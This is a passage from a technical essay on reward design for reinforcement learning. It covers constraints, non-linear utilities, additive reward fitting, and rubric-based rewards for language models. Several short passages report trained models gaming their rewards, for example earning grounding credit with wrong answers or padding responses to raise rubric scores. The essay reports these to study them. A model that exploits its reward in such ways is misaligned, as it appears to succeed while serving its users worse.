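The designer wants to maximise the expected *r*₁ while keeping the expected *r*₂ at zero or above. A fair coin toss between RL and RR has expected totals of (0.5, 0), which meet the constraint. The designer prefers this toss to getting LL for certain, because LL's totals of (1, −1) violate the constraint.

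Now suppose each option happens only half the time, and RR happens the other half. The first option becomes (0.25, 0.5) and the second becomes (0.5, 0). Both meet the constraint, and the second has more *r*₁, so the preference reverses. Independence forbids this, because the added chance of RR is the same on both sides. The preference reverses because RR has a surplus of *r*₂, which offsets the shortfall from LL even though the two never occur in the same run.

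A weighted sum does not solve the problem. The best the agent can do within the constraint is to choose RR half the time and LL or RL the other half, for an expected *r*₁ of 0.5. If *r*₂ has half the weight of *r*₁, LL, RL and RR all score 0.5, so this mixture is optimal, but so is always choosing LL, which breaks the constraint. With a slightly smaller weight on *r*₂, the agent always breaks the constraint, and with a slightly larger one it always chooses RR and gets no *r*₁.

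The constraint also violates continuity, which requires some mixture of the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle one. Bowling and colleagues give an example of this that mistakenly treats RR as breaking the constraint, but using LR instead fixes it. A toss between RL and RR, with (0.5, 0), is better than a toss between LR and RR, with (0, 0), which is better than LR, with (0, −1). If the mixture of the best and worst options includes any chance of LR, its expected *r*₂ is below zero and it is worse than the middle option. If it includes no chance of LR, it is better than the middle option.

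Whether these violations count against the designer depends on what the constraint is for. If *r*₂ measures the safety of a single trip, it is odd to excuse a dangerous trip because the taxi might have made a safe one instead. But if a city limits the average emissions of a whole fleet, a clean trip by one taxi offsets a dirty trip by another. The trips are then parts of one outcome instead of alternatives, so independence does not apply to them separately. The city's preferences over the fleet's total emissions can therefore satisfy all four axioms, and a scalar reward can represent them if each taxi's reward depends on what the rest of the fleet has already emitted.

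## Applying a non-linear utility per step, per episode or on average

A designer who values food and water more together than apart also has to specify how close in time they must arrive. A village without storage may need both in the same delivery. A village with a warehouse may need both by the end of the day, and an aid agency that runs hundreds of flights may only need its deliveries to balance over the year. The designer can use the same utility function in all three cases, but would apply it to the rewards from each step in the first, the total for each episode in the second, and the average over episodes in the third. The best policy may change as a result.

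### Three places for the utility

Let **r**ₜ be the vector of rewards at step *t*, here the tonnes of food and water delivered, and let *u* turn such a vector into one number. An episode is one run from start to finish. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, compare three criteria:

- Per step: E[Σₜ γᵗ·*u*(**r**ₜ)], the expected sum of each step's utility.
- Per episode: E[*u*(Σₜ γᵗ·**r**ₜ)], the expected utility of an episode's total.
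- On average: *u*(E[Σₜ γᵗ·**r**ₜ]), the utility of the expected total.

Researchers usually call the per-episode criterion expected scalarised return (ESR) and the average one scalarised expected return (SER).

The three agree if *u* is a weighted sum, *u*(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y*. Sums and expectations can then change places with the weights, so each formula becomes

*w*₁·E[Σₜ γᵗ*x*ₜ] + *w*₂·E[Σₜ γᵗ*y*ₜ].

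With a non-linear utility, the designer has to choose whether to apply it per step, per episode or on average. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the per-episode criterion when each episode's outcome matters and the average criterion when only the average over many episodes does. A patient who goes through a treatment once cares about their own outcome, whereas a company that processes thousands of videos a day can judge its servers by average speed and power use. Mertens and colleagues illustrate the per-step criterion with car collisions. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, which makes one violent crash more dangerous than many light bumps.

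### Five ways to supply the village

The flood-relief drone from the weighted-sum example could deliver a tonne of food (*P*), a tonne of water (*Q*), 0.4 tonnes of each (*C*), or toss a coin between *P* and *Q* (*F*). Each of these policies has a single-step episode. A fifth policy, *D*, takes two steps, delivering a tonne of food in the first and a tonne of water in the second. The scores below use *u* = min(*x*, *y*) and no discounting.

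| policy | per step | per episode | on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P*, food only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Q*, water only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *C*, a mixed load | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| *F*, coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| *D*, food then water | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The coin toss beats the mixed load when the utility is applied on average, but is worthless when it is applied per episode. *D* is worthless per step because no single delivery contains both. *D* also benefits from a second trip, but a drone that flew *C* twice would still score only 0.8 in every column.

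With this utility, a policy's score rises or stays the same from per step to per episode to average, because adding up more deliveries before taking the minimum lets a surplus at one time make up for a shortage at another. For any concave utility, the per-episode score is never above the average score. A utility is concave if the utility of a mixture of two vectors is always at least the same mixture of their utilities.

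*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with *u* = log *x* + log *y*. A balanced action scores log 16 whether *u* is applied to each episode's totals or to the average totals. A coin toss between two lopsided actions scores log 9 if *u* is applied per episode and log 25 if it is applied to the average. Totals of (4, 4) for the balanced action and (9, 1) and (1, 9) for the others would produce these scores.

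Exclusion creates the opposite danger. Let *x* and *y* be doses of the two medicines that are poisonous together, and let *u* = |*x* − *y*|, so that one dose of either medicine alone is worth 1, and giving neither or one dose of both is worth 0. Giving one medicine in the morning and the other in the evening scores 2 if *u* is applied at each step and summed, twice as much as giving only one of them, but 0 if *u* is applied to the total doses over the episode. If the first medicine is still in the patient's blood that evening, an agent trained on the per-step criterion will learn to give both and poison the patient.

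The average criterion has a different problem with exclusion, because it needs a utility for amounts that nobody receives. A coin toss between the medicines gives every patient exactly one dose, so it is worth 1 per episode. The expected amounts are half a dose of each, and preferences over whole doses do not determine the utility of that combination. The formulas |*x* − *y*| and 1 − |*x* + *y* − 1| give the same utilities for whole doses, but half a dose of each is worth 0 under the first and 1 under the second.

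### A month of toxic work

Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem can involve all three timescales. Their example is a company that assigns three workers to three toxic tasks each day for 30 days. A large dose in one day can cause immediate harm, a moderate dose can cause harm over a month, and a small dose can cause harm over years.

The tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10, and the workers have skills of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity times (1 − the worker's skill), plus some noise, so the most toxic task gives the first worker a dose of about 17.5 and the third about 56. Each worker's utility falls along an S-shaped curve as the dose rises, reaching one half at a dose of 25 in the per-step version and at a monthly dose of 400 in the other two. The company's utility is the sum of the workers' utilities.

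| criterion | algorithm | schedule learned |
|---|---|---|
| Per step | deep Q-network | workers mostly stay on the task that suits their skill |
| Per episode | expected utility policy gradient | workers switch tasks and all end the month near 400 |
| On average | modified proximal policy optimisation | workers 1 and 2 rotate and stay under 400, while worker 3 is overexposed |
| All three | evolution strategy | worker 3 gets the most toxic task even more often |

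No schedule can keep all three workers' expected doses at or below 400. Apart from noise, a worker's dose divided by one minus their skill equals the toxicity of the task. The toxicities total 105 a day, or 3,150 a month, however the tasks are assigned. Doses of exactly 400 each would account for only 400 × (4 + 2.5 + 1.25) = 3,100. Mertens and colleagues also conclude that the company needs more workers or better protection.

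With the S-shaped curve, sacrificing one worker then gives a higher total. If all three workers end the month at about 400, each scores about 0.5, for a total of 1.5. If worker 3 does the most toxic task every day, worker 1 the second most toxic and worker 2 the least toxic, workers 1 and 2 score almost 1 each and worker 3 scores almost 0, for a total of nearly 2.

This fixed schedule also scores higher than the balanced one under the per-episode criterion, because the noise is too small to reverse the comparison. The per-episode algorithm therefore probably missed the best schedule, and the choice of criterion alone doesn't explain why one algorithm protected worker 3 and another did not. Mertens and colleagues used a different algorithm for each criterion and only three random seeds per experiment, and they present the results as a proof of concept.

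The per-step schedule also has a problem. If worker 1 always does the most toxic task, their daily dose averages under 25 but totals about 525 over the month.

Mertens and colleagues computed the combined criterion by multiplying the three utilities, a method they call heuristic. Multiplication gives a low score to any schedule that does badly on one timescale. But each utility first adds up the workers' scores, so a schedule can do well overall even if one worker scores zero on all three timescales.

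Kim and colleagues combine the per-episode and average criteria in a single formula, *G*(E[*F*(**R**)]), where **R** is the vector of reward totals for an episode. *F* computes one or more utilities for each episode, and *G* combines their averages. The formula reduces to the average criterion if *F* leaves the totals unchanged, and to the per-episode criterion if *G* is a plain sum.

Suppose a drone serves two villages that each need food and water on the same day, and the designer wants to treat the villages equally over time. *F* can be the smaller of the two amounts each village receives that day, and *G* the smaller of the villages' average values of *F*. One plan is to toss a coin each day and bring the chosen village a tonne of both goods, which scores 0.5. Another is to toss a coin to decide which village gets the food and which gets the water. This plan scores 0, as it should, because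 neither village ever gets both goods on the same day. Scoring by the minimum of the four average amounts would instead give both plans 0.5. Kim and colleagues' method requires a smooth *F*, so the designer would replace the minimum in *F* with a smooth approximation.

### Planning with a running total

Most planning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, the backwards calculation that gives each state a single value. This works because earlier rewards add the same amount to every option and so cannot change which is best. With a non-linear utility of the episode's total, earlier rewards can change which option is best.

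In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) give an example in which the utility is the product of the total rewards for two objectives. An agent can choose future rewards of (1, 1) or (10, 0). If it counts only future rewards, the products are 1 and 0, so the first option seems better. But if the agent has already collected (0, 10), the final totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so the second option is better.

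Their solution adds the total so far, **R**, and the number of steps left, *t*, to the state *s*. In an episode of *T* steps, the values are

*V*(*s*, **R**, 0) = *u*(**R**),

*V*(*s*, **R**, *t*) = maxₐ Σ Pr(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *V*(*s*′, **R** + γ^(*T*−*t*)·**r**(*s*, *a*), *t* − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. The utility appears only at the end, and earlier values are averages of later ones.

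Peng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a taxi that has three steps left and starts in neighbourhood A. A ride in A earns (1, 0), a ride in B earns (0, 1), and driving from A to B earns nothing. With the product as utility and no discount, the calculation runs backwards:

1. With no steps left, the value is the product of the totals.
2. With one step left, a taxi in B with (1, 0) can serve a ride and finish with (1, 1), which is worth 1. A taxi in A with (2, 0) can only finish with a product of 0.
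3. With two steps left, a taxi in A with (1, 0) should therefore drive to B instead of serving another ride.
4. With three steps left, a taxi in A with (0, 0) should serve a ride, because that leads to the situation in step 3. If it drives to B first, it can no longer finish with a positive product.

The taxi serves a ride the first time it chooses an action in A and drives away the second time. No deterministic policy based only on its location can do this. No weighted sum would lead to this plan, just as none would lead to the drone's mixed load.

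The number of possible totals can be very large, especially with discounting. Peng and colleagues' algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration, rounds each total down to a multiple of some α. Its running time grows with (*T*/α)^*d* for *T* steps and *d* objectives. With 100 steps and α = 1, there are 10,000 combinations for two objectives but ten billion for five. Peng and colleagues prove that the plan can be made as close to optimal as desired by rounding finely enough, provided that small changes in the totals cause only small changes in utility. The minimum of two amounts meets this condition, but a bonus for delivering at least ten tonnes does not.

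They tested the algorithm on a taxi that had to balance several queues of passengers. With the geometric mean of the totals as utility, it scored 7.56 for two queues, against 6.41 for the best alternative, and 2.31 against 1.18 for five queues. A weighted sum scored 0 in both cases. With the minimum as utility, however, the algorithm scored 3.00 for two queues, while a method that switched between single-queue policies at fixed intervals scored 4.07. The rounding in these tests was coarser than the guarantee requires.

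A few utilities of a single total can be optimized without tracking the running total. According to *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), only linear and exponential utilities satisfy a Bellman equation. Ávila Pires and colleagues specify that this result applies to episodes of limited length without discounting. Exponential utilities work because *e*^(past + future) = *e*^past · *e*^future, so past reward multiplies the value of every option by the same positive number and doesn't change their order.

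Non-linear utilities also complicate reward shaping, the practice of adding small rewards to guide learning. Under certain conditions, these extra rewards do not change the best policy for an agent that maximises the sum of its rewards. Vamplew and colleagues warn that the extra rewards may change it if the agent applies a non-linear utility to that sum, and suggest treating them as a separate objective.

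### Learning to balance averages

Under the average criterion, the value of another tonne of water depends on what the policy delivers in other episodes, so a running total does not solve the problem. Algorithms can instead weight each good and adjust the weights as the policy changes. With *u* = log *x* + log *y*, the weight on each good is one divided by its expected amount. If a policy averages 0.8 tonnes of food and 0.2 tonnes of water, the weights are 1.25 and 5, so training pushes the policy towards water. The weights are equal when the policy averages 0.5 tonnes of each.

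The algorithm has to estimate these weights from a limited number of episodes, which introduces a bias. Suppose the true average is 0.5 tonnes of food, so the correct weight is 2, and the algorithm is equally likely to estimate the average as 0.4 or 0.6. Its estimate of the food is right on average, but the resulting weights, 2.5 and 1.67, average to 2.08.

Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026) show in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that this bias explains why earlier policy-gradient methods needed a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴ to come within ε of the best utility, ignoring logarithmic factors. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many samples. Their method needs a number proportional to only 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Both rates exclude error caused by too limited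 a class of policies.

Their method, multi-level Monte Carlo, uses mostly small batches and occasionally a large one. It draws a batch of 2^*q* episodes with probability 1/2^*q*, then compares the weights estimated from the whole batch with those from half of it. It multiplies the difference by 2^*q* to compensate for how rarely it draws that batch size. On average these corrections telescope, so the bias is the same as if the algorithm always used the largest batch. Each batch size adds only one episode on average, since 2^*q* × 1/2^*q* = 1.

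Ganesh and Aggarwal also prove that the simpler method achieves the 1/ε² rate if the utility is smooth enough. The sum of logarithms qualifies as long as every average stays above some positive level. The minimum satisfies neither theorem's assumptions, because its weights change abruptly when food and water are equal. A designer whose goals are perfect complements would have to use a smooth approximation of the minimum.

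*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) extends such guarantees to environments with too many states to list, if known features describe how the environment changes. The utility is a concave function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. The algorithm needs about 1/ε⁴ episodes if it collects new data for every update. If it reuses old episodes, it needs about 1/ε², apart from an error that depends on the class of policies.

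Their assumptions allow little complementarity, though. The utility is a sum over time steps, and in the basic version the weight on each action in each state depends only on how often the agent takes that action there. That makes the utility additive across actions and states, so frequent water deliveries cannot make food more valuable. A relaxed version lets each weight depend on a limited number of other frequencies, but only within the same time step.

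### Changing the reward instead of the algorithm

A designer might try to avoid these algorithms by building the non-linear utility into the reward. Suppose one policy always has a return of 5 and another has a return of 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The risky policy has the higher expected return, 5.5, but a designer who values returns by their square root prefers the safe one, since √5 is about 2.24 and half of √11 is about 1.66. To build this preference into the reward, the designer would need a new Markov reward whose return always equals the square root of the old return.

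Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward cannot, in general, reproduce a non-linear utility of another Markov reward's return. Their Theorem 2 shows that if two Markov rewards have the same discount, of at least 0.5, and their returns rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A designer can therefore change the return's units and zero point by changing the reward, but cannot replace it with its square root, logarithm or exponential, or with any other standard formula for risk aversion.

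A sequence of the best and worst actions can have the same return as repeating an intermediate action. Take a discount of 0.5 and three actions with rewards of 0, 0.75 and 1. Repeating the middle action forever gives a return of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. Taking the best action twice and then the worst one forever also gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A new reward with the same ranking must preserve this tie. If it assigns *p*, *m* and *q* to the worst, middle and best actions, then 2*m* = 1.5*q* + 0.5*p*, so *m* must lie three quarters of the way from *p* to *q*. With any discount of at least 0.5, repeating any intermediate action ties with some sequence of the best and worst actions, so the designer can choose only *p* and *q*, which set the zero point and the units.

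Skalse and Abate leave open whether the discount has to be at least 0.5, but the theorem needs some lower limit. With a discount of 0.1, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 rank all sequences in the same order as rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, because the first step at which two sequences differ outweighs everything after it, but neither return is a rescaled version of the other. This exception matters little in practice, since designers typically use discounts of 0.9 or more.

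The theorem also assumes a fixed discount. Suppose *G* is an undiscounted total of rewards and its utility is 1 − *e*^(−*G*), so each additional unit adds less than the one before. If the first reward is *r*, this utility equals 1 − *e*^(−*r*) plus *e*^(−*r*) times the utility of the remaining rewards. An immediate reward of 1 − *e*^(−*r*) with a variable discount of *e*^(−*r*) can therefore represent it.

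Finally, the theorem compares all sequences of states and actions, including physically impossible ones. If the environment is a tree, where only one path leads to each state, the state reveals the whole past and a Markov reward can represent any function of the original return. Skalse and Abate object that a designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to write such a reward, and that it would not produce the same behaviour in a different environment.

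## Fitting an additive reward to non-additive preferences

In the examples so far, the designer knew the utility of every outcome and looked for a reward to match it. In practice, designers often estimate a reward from human judgements or assemble it from several scores. If they use a sum with one term per component, they will get numbers even when the components interact, and they can't tell from the numbers alone that the interactions are missing.

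### The best additive fit for each designer

Suppose a designer reports the utility of all four bundles at the shelves, and a program fits the score *k* + *r*ₐ·*A* + *r*ᵦ·*B*. Here *A* is 1 if the agent has item *a* and 0 otherwise, *B* is defined the same way for item *b*, and *k* is the score for having neither. The program uses least squares to choose *k*, *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ, minimising the sum of the squared differences between the scores and the reported utilities.

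| | neither | *a* alone | *b* alone | both | fitted reward per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild complements | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | |
| fitted score | −0.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 4.25 | 2.5 |
| Strict complements | 0 | −1 | −1 | 3 | |
| fitted score | −1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| Exclusion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| fitted score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An item's fitted reward is the average of the value it adds with the other item and the value it adds without it. One volume of the dictionary adds 1 alone and 4 with the other volume, so its fitted reward is 2.5. Within each row, all the errors are the same size, a quarter of the interaction term.

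The fitted reward preserves the order of the bundles for mild complements. For strict complements, the fit gives the earlier rewards of 1.5 per item, which wrongly rank a lone padlock above nothing. For exclusion, the value an item adds on its own cancels the value it removes when the other item is present, so the learned reward is zero and gives no guidance on what to collect.

These fits assume that all four bundles are equally common in the data. If *a* alone and *b* alone are equally common but "both" is rarer than "neither", the exclusion designer's fitted reward per item becomes positive. This imbalance is likely when the data come from careful people, who rarely give a patient two medicines that are poisonous together. If "both" never appears, rewards of 1 per item fit the data perfectly and predict a score of 2 for the pair, so an agent that maximises the score will collect both.

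### Reward models trained on comparisons

Developers of language models usually ask people which of two responses is better, not how much each is worth. They then train a reward model, a network that gives each response a score, to predict the answers. The usual link between scores and answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(*X* preferred to *Y*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−[*r*(*X*) − *r*(*Y*)])).

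Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual answers as probable as possible.

This formula allows interactions within a response. The reward models in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) are language models with a final layer that outputs a single number, so the network can process the whole response before scoring it. Such a model can learn to give 1 to a response that recommends only one of the two medicines and 0 to one that recommends both.

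Adding scores that a model gave separately loses the interaction. A chatbot might recommend one medicine in its first turn and the other in its third. If the reward model scores each turn alone, both turns get 1 and the total is 2. A reward model given the whole conversation could instead deduct a point in the third turn. The same loss can occur when adding scores for a robot's steps, separate responses to the same person, or separate criteria for one response.

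Methods that learn from comparisons of whole trajectories often assume such a sum. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, assume that utility is a linear function of features, or measured properties, added up over a trajectory's steps, and note that this assumption is widespread. If the features of a step leave out what the agent already holds, the model cannot learn an exclusion from any number of comparisons. When people compare every pair of bundles equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit for the exclusion designer again gives both items a reward of zero.

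Drago and colleagues drop the completeness axiom by letting people answer "incomparable", and they learn a separate utility for each objective. In their model, this answer is more likely the more the objectives disagree. With one simple choice of constants, a route that is better by 2 on both speed and safety has a 66% chance of being preferred. If it is better by 2 on speed but worse by 2 on safety, there is a 78% chance that a person will call the routes incomparable.

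The answers don't fully determine the separate utilities. With two objectives, they don't determine which is which or how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities fit the same answers, although all of them agree on the total. The method also doesn't recover complements or exclusions, because each objective is still a sum over steps. Someone with the exclusion preferences can compare every pair of bundles, so they have no reason to answer "incomparable".

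### Rankings that a linear reward cannot match

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, study rewards that are a weighted sum of a response's features. If three responses are described by a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2 respectively, a linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings, because the response with value 1 can never come first or last.

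They also give an exact test for whether a linear reward can match a set of strict preferences. For each preference, the test subtracts the features of the worse option from those of the better one. A matching reward exists unless some of these differences, multiplied by positive weights, add up to zero. For exclusion, the same two preferences that ruled out an additive score also fail this test. With the features (*A*, *B*), the differences are (1, 0) for *a* alone over neither and (−1, 0) for *b* alone over both, which add up to zero. If the designer adds the pair term *A*·*B* as a third feature, a linear reward can produce any ranking of the four bundles, so it fails to represent an interaction only when the features omit it.

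The fitting method can also cause errors. Luise Ge and others showed that a linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry model can score one response above another even when everyone prefers the other. Nasipuri and colleagues later fitted a linear reward with a linear program that penalises each majority preference the reward gets wrong. They tested it on votes from groups of five people who each ranked four AI-written statements. Their reward reversed 1.4% of the majority preferences (counting unanimous ones), while the Bradley–Terry fit reversed 17.5%. Both rewards were linear and used the same 768 features, so most of the Bradley–Terry errors came from the fitting method. But they counted errors on the same votes they used for fitting, so the results are weak evidence of how either reward would rank new statements.

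### Correct and safe

Correctness and safety are complements when a response needs both. Correct instructions that injure the reader are worth little, and so is a safe answer that is wrong. According to *Preference Orchestrator* (2025), developers with several reward models typically combine them in a weighted sum, so the value of one property doesn't depend on the other. Other rules for combining them make it depend. In this table, each property scores 0 or 1.

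| rule | neither | correct only | safe only | both | interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Same sum, zero if unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Product or minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also mentions training a network to combine the scores. Such a network could learn any row of the table if its training data included all four kinds of response.

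*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) addresses the problem that two responses with different levels of helpfulness and harm can have the same weighted average. It transforms each score separately using the Inada conditions, which economists use to make the first units of a good matter much more than later ones. Like the square roots that favoured the drone's mixed load, this can favour a balanced response over a lopsided one. But if the developer then adds the transformed scores, the interaction term is still zero.

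Exclusion needs a different solution. Suppose either of two medicines is acceptable but recommending both is dangerous, and a response earns one point for each medicine it recommends. Adding the points gives 2 to a response that recommends both and 1 to a response that recommends only one. Multiplying them gives 1 and 0, so the dangerous response still scores higher. The designer can replace the two criteria with one, "recommends exactly one of the two medicines", or add a rule that sets the reward to zero if the response recommends both.

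### Rubrics and vetoes

Many developers now write such criteria into a rubric, a checklist for a particular prompt. Another language model, the judge, decides which criteria a response meets. In the standard formula, the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this explicit aggregation in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and they use weights of 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. A response can therefore make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting one important and one optional criterion. They also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single score. This worked best overall, and they warn that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle".

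*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training a model that uses tools, describes the same weakness. The reward added points for grounding to points for correctness, so the model could earn the grounding points with a wrong answer.

Several papers from 2026 add a veto to the sum:

- *CARE* (2026) multiplies the reward by zero if the response violates any of its constraints against reward hacking.
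- In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the final answer as well as the credit from the rubric.
- Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, set the reward to zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.
- *RUBAS* (2026), a rubric for the safety of AI agents, gives a penalty score to the part of the rubric that contains the violated criterion. It then averages the parts, so good scores elsewhere can still compensate.

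Yu and colleagues' method beat training on verifiable answers alone, averaging 78.1 against 76.4 on one of three training sets. The two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the veto contributed.

### Changing only how the criteria combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) isolates the effect of the combination rule by training a small language model on medical questions with the same criteria combined in different ways. It measures coverage, which is the score on a benchmark's detailed rubrics, similar to those used in training. It also measures appropriateness, which is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the response clearly states that the patient needs emergency care.

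| reward | appropriateness | coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping changes how much reward the model gains from each criterion. Suppose a group contains two criteria of weight 1, the right decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water. The group earns 2 if both hold and 0 otherwise. If the model gets the decision right 10% of the time, always adding the reminder raises its average reward by 0.2, compared with 1 under a plain sum. Once it always adds the reminder, getting the decision right more often raises the reward twice as much as under the sum.

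Other changes made little difference. Appropriateness was 27.1 with half the response limit and 25.3 with different weights in the sum. No combination rule restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. The groups' scores are still summed, so the model can still gain by adding material. The effect also depends on the subject. In writing tasks, the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points.

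Requiring everything to hold at once can make it harder for a model to learn. When the paper merged all the groups into one, about two thirds of the sets of responses sampled during training contained only responses with the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from those sets. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues defend weighted criteria in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* because with partial credit the model can learn which of its imperfect responses are better.

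Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* that a strict rule can do worse than a sum. They studied criteria that depend on one another, for example when credit for using evidence should count only if the facts are right. Averaged over three benchmarks, a model scored 66.4 when trained with a plain sum, 64.0 with a hard gate that removes the credit entirely when the judge rejects the facts, and 72.6 with their own method, which reduces the credit gradually. The three methods ranked in the same order with a second model.

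The gradual version multiplies a criterion's score by *q* + (1 − *q*)·λ, where *q* is the estimated probability that the condition the criterion depends on holds, and λ is the share of credit that remains if it fails. Suppose the judge gives the use of evidence 0.9 but estimates only a 30% chance that the facts are right. With λ = 0.2, the credit is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.4. A hard gate would give 0, and a plain sum would give 0.9. Because judges make mistakes, a hard gate sometimes removes credit that the response deserved.

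This formula adds an interaction term for each chosen pair of criteria. It can also express exclusion, for example with a penalty of 2 that applies only when a response recommends both medicines. A person or another language model still has to identify which criteria depend on each other.

Two other studies seem to suggest that the combination rule matters less. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the criteria fixed and measured how often the total score favoured the better of two responses. With one judge, a flat weighted list did so 73.2% of the time, compared with 72.2% to 72.6% for three alternatives with different weights or a tree structure. But a weighted sum is additive whatever its weights, and so is a tree that takes a weighted average at every branch. The test also used existing responses, whereas training can lead a model to produce new ones that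 exploit the sum.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that equal weights don't give criteria equal influence. If meeting one criterion raises the judge's score by 20 on average and meeting another raises it by 10, the first counts twice as much. Equalising these increases made the rankings less accurate. However, they define the correct ranking by the number of criteria each response meets. That standard already assumes that criteria don't interact, so the result can't show whether a sum matches what people want.

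### Questions that reveal an interaction

A designer can find an interaction by changing one component while holding the other at two levels. For the two medicines, the questions are:

1. If the patient has taken nothing, is it better to give the first medicine or not?
2. If the patient has taken the second medicine, is it better to give the first or not?

If the answers differ, no additive reward fits. The designer should also ask the same questions with the medicines swapped, because the preference can reverse for one medicine but not the other. For example, if the utilities are 0 for neither, 1 for *a* alone, 3 for *b* alone and 2 for both, adding *a* helps without *b* but hurts with it, while adding *b* helps either way. Comparing *a* alone with *b* alone, or neither with both, can't reveal a reversal because both medicines change at once.

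Mild complements pass this test, so the designer also needs to know how strong the preferences are. The designer can ask about coin flips, as in the test for additive independence, or count how often people choose each option. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, people prefer one volume of the dictionary to nothing 73% of the time, and both volumes to one 98% of the time. The log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are 1 and 4, so the interaction term is their difference, 3. With 100 answers to each question, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.8. But the method relies on people choosing less consistently when the options are close in value. If everyone always prefers more volumes, both frequencies are 100% and the designer can't estimate the interaction from them.

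Ordinary comparison data are poorly suited to measuring how criteria interact because two responses usually differ in many ways. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a preference between two responses does not show which criteria either one met. To study correctness and safety, the designer could instead prepare four versions of one response: the original, one with a factual error, one with an unsafe step and one with both. People's ratings of the four versions would show how much the effect of one flaw depends on the other, and the designer could compare this interaction with the one in the reward's scores.

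*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested its rewards with single edits before training. Across 300 clinical cases, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A paraphrase changed the reward by about 1 point, so the deletion had no clear effect. Making the naming and deletion edits separately and together would show whether the value of naming the item depends on the advice being there.

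For 20 items, 400 questions cover every pair when the agent has nothing else. Of these, 20 are about adding an item to nothing and 380 are about adding one item to another. To find a three-way interaction like the combination lock's, the designer also has to ask about adding an item when the agent already has two others.

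## What optimising the wrong reward does to the outcome

The harm from a missing interaction depends on the choices open to the agent. Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 to buy food and water for the flooded village, at a price of 1 per tonne. The villagers need both equally, so *x* tonnes of food and *y* tonnes of water are worth min(*x*, *y*). The agent's reward is *x* + 0.99*y*. Food earns slightly more reward for the same money, so the agent spends everything on food. Its purchase, (10, 0), has a reward of 10 and is worth nothing. The best purchase, (5, 5), has a reward of 9.95 and is worth 5.

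A larger budget increases the loss. With 100 to spend, the agent buys 100 tonnes of food, which are still worth 0, when it could have bought 50 tonnes of each.

### The same reward at a different price

Diminishing rewards solve this particular problem. If the reward is √*x* + √*y*, the agent buys (5, 5), and at equal prices it splits any other budget evenly too. But if the price of water rises to 4, the agent buys water only while another tonne earns at least four times as much reward as another tonne of food. It therefore buys 16 times as much food as water, ending up with (8, 0.5), worth 0.5, although it could afford (2, 2), worth 2.

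| reward | purchase when water costs 1 | worth | purchase when water costs 4 | worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* + 0.99*y* | (10, 0) | 0 | (10, 0) | 0 |
| √*x* + √*y* | (5, 5) | 5 | (8, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| log *x* + log *y* | (5, 5) | 5 | (5, 1.25) | 1.25 |
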